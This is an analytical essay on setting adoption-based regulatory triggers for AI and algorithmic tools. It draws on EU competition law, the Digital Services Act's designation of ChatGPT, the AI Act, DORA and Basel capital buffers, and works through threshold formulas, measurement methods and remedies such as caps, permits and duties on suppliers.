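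Once the 50% threshold is crossed, the Commission may remove the contracts' automatic exemption. Ordinary competition law then applies to them, but they do not become illegal just because they have lost the exemption. The Commission must give firms at least six months to adapt, and may spare those too small to contribute significantly to the combined effect. It appears never to have used this power, which dates from 1999, so there is no record of how well it works. A plain licence for pricing software contains no restriction of the kind the power covers, so a legislature would have to pass a new law to apply the same design to that software.

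The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, counts each service's users separately. Extra duties apply to any platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. ChatGPT became subject to these duties as a search engine in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It is one of 28 services with these duties, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Five chatbots with 40 million users each would stay below the threshold, even if they ran on the same model and gave the same answers.

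The AI Act also applies its tests to one model at a time. It places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has the capabilities needed to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can also designate a model based on criteria that include its number of registered end-users. The Act treats a model's reach as giving it a high impact on the EU market, unless shown otherwise, once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left these criteria unchanged.

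Ten thousand is a tiny share of the EU's more than 30 million businesses, but far more than a local market contains. All twenty landlords in the earlier town could use one model and still leave it far below the threshold. Reaching 10,000 is also not enough to trigger the duties. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, interpret the Act as covering only risks specific to the most advanced models. A model could then lose its systemic-risk status when newer ones overtake it, even if just as many firms still rely on it. They consider the Digital Services Act better at identifying systemic risk, partly because it has no such restriction.

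Financial supervisors look at how many firms depend on one supplier. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, they can designate a technology company as critical after considering how many financial firms use it for important functions, how large those firms are and how easily they could switch. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten financial stability, and the law sets no numerical threshold. Both regimes are based on one supplier's reach. Their duties mainly concern outages and cyberattacks, so an AI system that ran without fault but gave eighty funds the same wrong signal would not breach them.

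Macroprudential rules, which are meant to protect the financial system as a whole, come closer to measuring convergence. Under the international Basel III standards, authorities can make banks hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast. The guideline amount rises steadily from zero, when the ratio of credit to national income is two percentage points above its trend, to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, when the ratio is ten points above. Banks therefore don't go from no duty to the full duty at a single threshold, and authorities normally give them up to a year's notice. The ratio counts all lending, whichever bank made it. But authorities have found it hard to recognise a boom in time, and the Bank of England now aims for about 2% extra capital even in normal conditions.

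### Working back from the point of harm

If harm begins when 40% of firms use a practice, duties triggered at 40% would come too late, because officials need time to count users and firms need time to comply. The trigger has to be low enough to allow for growth in adoption during that time.

On the S-curve used earlier, the ratio of users to non-users doubles every six months, so adoption itself starts out doubling about that often. At 40% there are two users for every three non-users. A year earlier the ratio was a quarter of that, or one user for every six non-users, which is 14% adoption. Two years earlier it was a sixteenth, or one user for every 24 non-users, which is 4%. A rule that takes one year to bite therefore needs a trigger at about 14%, and one that takes two years needs a trigger at about 4%. The general formula is

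t / (1 − t) = h / (1 − h) × 2^(−L/D)

where t is the trigger, h the adoption rate at which harm begins, L the time from trigger to compliance, and D the time in which the ratio doubles.

| Harm begins at | Trigger if the rule takes one year | Trigger if it takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 9.7% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 14.3% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 27.3% | 8.6% |

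Suppose a regulator expects harm to begin at 40% adoption and sets the trigger at 14%, which gives firms a year to comply. If harm begins at 30%, the public suffers about four months of harm before the duties start. If harm begins at 60%, the duties start seven months early. Misjudging how fast adoption grows can be worse. If the ratio of adopters to non-adopters doubles every three months instead of six, adoption passes 40% six months after the trigger and reaches 73% by the time firms have to comply.

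ChatGPT's designation shows how slow the process can be. Its search feature had about 41.3 million monthly EU users in the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. OpenAI reported 120 million in October 2025, and the Commission hoped to finish the designation in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. Officials also had to settle whether a law written for platforms and search engines covered a chatbot. They made the designation on 31 August 2026, and the duties begin in January 2027, about 15 months after OpenAI published the figure. With that lead time, the trigger in the example would have to be 10.5%.

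Growth is also hard to predict. In the EU, which has about 450 million people, the ratio of ChatGPT search users to non-users rose 3.6-fold in the six months after March 2025. At that pace, there would have been about 255 million users in the six months to March 2026. The actual number was 159 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

When the harm has no clear starting point, as is often the case, the right adoption level depends on what the duty costs. In the town with twenty landlords, tenants whose landlords use the program gain $8 a month if only one landlord uses it, and $2 less for each additional landlord who does. Under New York's rule, these tenants gain $6 however many landlords use the program, so the rule should start to bind at the third landlord, or 12% of apartments. If suppliers offer no version that complies, tenants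 gain nothing under the rule, and it should start to bind at the sixth landlord, or 24%. In both cases, the trigger has to come earlier by the length of the lead time.

A regulator can set a higher trigger if it shortens the lead time, for instance by publishing its guidance and test methods in advance. It can also split the duties. At 4% adoption, suppliers might only have to register and keep records. The more expensive duties would follow at 14%, when the regulator would have better evidence about whether 40% was the right estimate.

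### Counting adoption

Supplier reports are the cheapest source of adoption data. The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines to publish their average number of users at least every six months. While adoption is growing, a six-month average roughly matches the level three months before the period ended, so the lead time should include that delay.

Suppliers also influence what counts as use. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives about 185.6 million monthly EU users for the six months to September 2026, but this figure covers only ChatGPT's search features. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that search users are only part of ChatGPT's audience, because the chatbot does not always search the web. A supplier of pricing software could similarly report only the landlords who accept its recommendations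 automatically. Supplier reports also miss firms that build their own software, and adding the reports together double-counts firms that use two products.

Regulators could measure adoption through a register filled in by the firms that use AI. EU financial firms must already keep a register of their technology contracts, including the subcontractors behind important services, and supervisors use these registers to find critical suppliers. A register of hiring software could record which base model each product uses, where its data come from and how many decisions it makes. The paperwork is hardest on small firms, but exempting them could mean that a register misses a practice entirely in a town where every landlord is small.

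Surveys can reach firms that build their own systems, but they are least precise when adoption is low. If 4% of firms use a practice, a random survey of 400 will usually give an estimate between 2% and 6%. On the S-curve, adoption takes about six months to grow from 2% to 4%, so a regulator relying on one survey could act half a year late. At 14% adoption, the error in a survey of the same size would usually equal no more than two or three months of growth.

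Officials can also infer adoption from firms' behaviour, as economists did using German petrol prices. They can find users who have not reported themselves this way, but only after those users' behaviour has changed, which may be too late for duties that begin at 4% adoption. The method is more useful for checking the other counts. If far more firms behave like users than suppliers have reported, the reports are probably incomplete.

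Every method must measure adoption as a share of the right market. Suppose a country has 100 towns of equal size, and 70% of landlords in 20 of them use a program that no one uses in the other 80. National adoption is 14%, barely enough to set off the one-year trigger, but adoption in the 20 towns is already far above 40%.

### Deciding what counts as the same model

A regulator who counts users of "the same" AI has to decide which products count as the same. Hacker and colleagues distinguish the failure of one widely used model from the simultaneous failure of several models with similar data or designs. These cases are hard to separate because vendors often build different products on one base model and train them further on their own data.

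Suppose 30% of employers use hiring product A, 25% use B, 20% use C and the rest use none. A and B run on the same language model, while B and C were trained on data from the same supplier. The highest adoption rate is 30% if the regulator counts by brand, 55% if it counts by base model, and 75% if it groups all products linked in any way. If duties begin at 40%, they apply under the second and third methods but not the first.

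Shared ingredients are also an imperfect guide to shared mistakes, because further training can make two products built on the same base model behave differently. Testing all the products together measures how similar their errors are, but it doesn't sort the products neatly into groups. Suppose the errors of products A and B have a correlation of 0.6, as do those of B and C, but those of A and C have a correlation of only 0.3. A cut-off of 0.5 would put B in the same group as both A and C, but keep A and C apart.

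A regulator can avoid grouping by averaging over pairs of employers. Each pair is scored on how closely the two employers' errors match: 1 if they use the same product, the measured correlation if they use different ones, and 0 if either uses none. Here the average is 0.38, the same as if 62% of employers used a single product and the rest used none (0.62 × 0.62 is about 0.38). If harm grows with the square of adoption, 62% is therefore the number to compare with the trigger. The regulator would have to repeat the tests, since a vendor can change its base model overnight.

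### How triggers go wrong

Firms may stop growing just below the threshold to avoid the duties. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that unusually many French companies had 49 employees, because several labour rules begin at 50. A software supplier could likewise turn customers away at 13% or split its product between two subsidiaries. The European Commission's block exemption addresses such splits by treating companies under common control as one. A single figure just under a threshold is weak evidence that a supplier is limiting its growth on purpose, since ChatGPT search was at that point in March 2025 and its reported user numbers were far higher six months later. It would be stronger evidence if several suppliers stopped growing there.

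If the trigger measures the whole market, a supplier cannot keep the count down this way. But each supplier has a reason to sign up customers quickly before the duties begin, especially if existing users will be exempt. A surge in new contracts soon after the law passes would suggest that suppliers are doing this.

Firms can also change suppliers without changing what they do. Suppose one pricing program sets rents for 80% of a town's rental homes, and duties begin when any one supplier reaches 50%. Half the program's users can move to a rival program that reacts to the market in the same way. Each supplier then has 40% and neither has any duties, but rents stay the same. Officials should suspect this if the largest supplier's share falls but prices or decisions remain just as similar. The Commission's test for vertical contracts would cover this case because it adds together restrictions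 with similar effects.

Duties may begin after firms already depend on the practice. Under the block exemption, a company whose market share rises above 30% keeps its exemption for two more calendar years. That may suit brewing, where shares change slowly, but a practice on the S-curve would go from 30% to 87% adoption in two years. Legislatures also postpone deadlines. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act moved its main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027. If duties were due one year after adoption reached 14%, the same 16-month delay would mean they began at 81% adoption instead of 40%. Warning signs include suppliers asking for more time because their customers have dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

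The AI Act also shows how a starting date can favour early adopters. High-risk systems on the market before the duties apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring model launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that an identical model launched two months later would face.

Such exemptions are particularly damaging when harm depends on adoption. In the earlier market with 100 firms, where n users cause (n²/100) million dollars of harm a year, suppose the duties begin at 14% adoption, but any firm that adopts the practice by the end of the following year may keep using it. If 40 firms use it by then, they would go on doing $16 million of harm a year, $4 million more than they gain, and the other 60 could never compete on equal terms. Applying the duties to every firm avoids this, though early adopters can fairly complain that latecomers caused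 the problem. Giving every firm the same transition period would partly address that complaint.

### Caps, permits and duties on suppliers

The most direct remedy is to cap the number of users. In the 100-firm market, the best cap is 15, which produces a net gain of $2.25 million a year. If some firms gain more from the practice than others, tradable permits can improve on a lottery. Suppose half the firms would gain $0.5 million each and half only $0.1 million. Handing out 15 permits at random would produce total gains of $4.5 million on average. If the holders can sell their permits, the firms that gain most will buy them, and total gains will rise to $7.5 million while the harm stays at $2.25 million.

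Permits need local limits, or firms in one town could buy them all and recreate the harm there. But a small town may have too few firms for a working market, and a large landlord might buy permits just to keep the software from its rivals. Permits that expire each year and go back to auction reduce this risk and the advantage of adopting first.

A fee per user is riskier when firms are alike, though it sounds simpler. If each firm gains $0.3 million from adopting, all 100 would adopt at a fee of $0.29 million and none would at $0.31 million. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when a regulator is unsure of firms' costs, quantity limits tend to work better than prices if harm rises steeply, as harm that depends on adoption often does.

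A regulator could instead cap each supplier's share and let every firm use some version of the practice. If five suppliers serve 20 firms each and their programs do not interact, each group causes $4 million of harm. Total harm is $20 million against gains of $30 million, so the net gain is $10 million, far more than 15 permits would produce. But this result depends on the programs being truly different. If firms with different programs add to one another's harm half as strongly as firms with the same program, total harm rises to $60 million and the market loses $30 million. If they add to it an eighth as strongly, the net gain is zero. Hiring models' errors are often much more alike than that, so capping each supplier's share of that market risks a net loss.

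If duties fall on the supplier, the regulator does not have to decide who may adopt. Once its program covers a stated share of a town, the supplier might have to advise each landlord separately, or let officials test the program. Every user would get the redesigned version on the same day, regardless of when it signed up. In the 100-firm market, a redesign that kept all the firms' gains would have to remove four fifths of the harm to match the cap of five equal suppliers. The supplier may not know how many firms use its rivals' products, so the regulator would have to publish the market-wide count. The duty also does not cover firms that build their own programs, which would need a matching obligation.

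In trading, nobody knows the adoption rate at which a crash becomes likely, so a single threshold is hard to defend. A sliding scale like the one for bank capital would work better. Limits on borrowing would tighten as tests showed traders' systems reacting more alike, and they would reduce forced sales even if the regulator had misjudged how similar the systems were.
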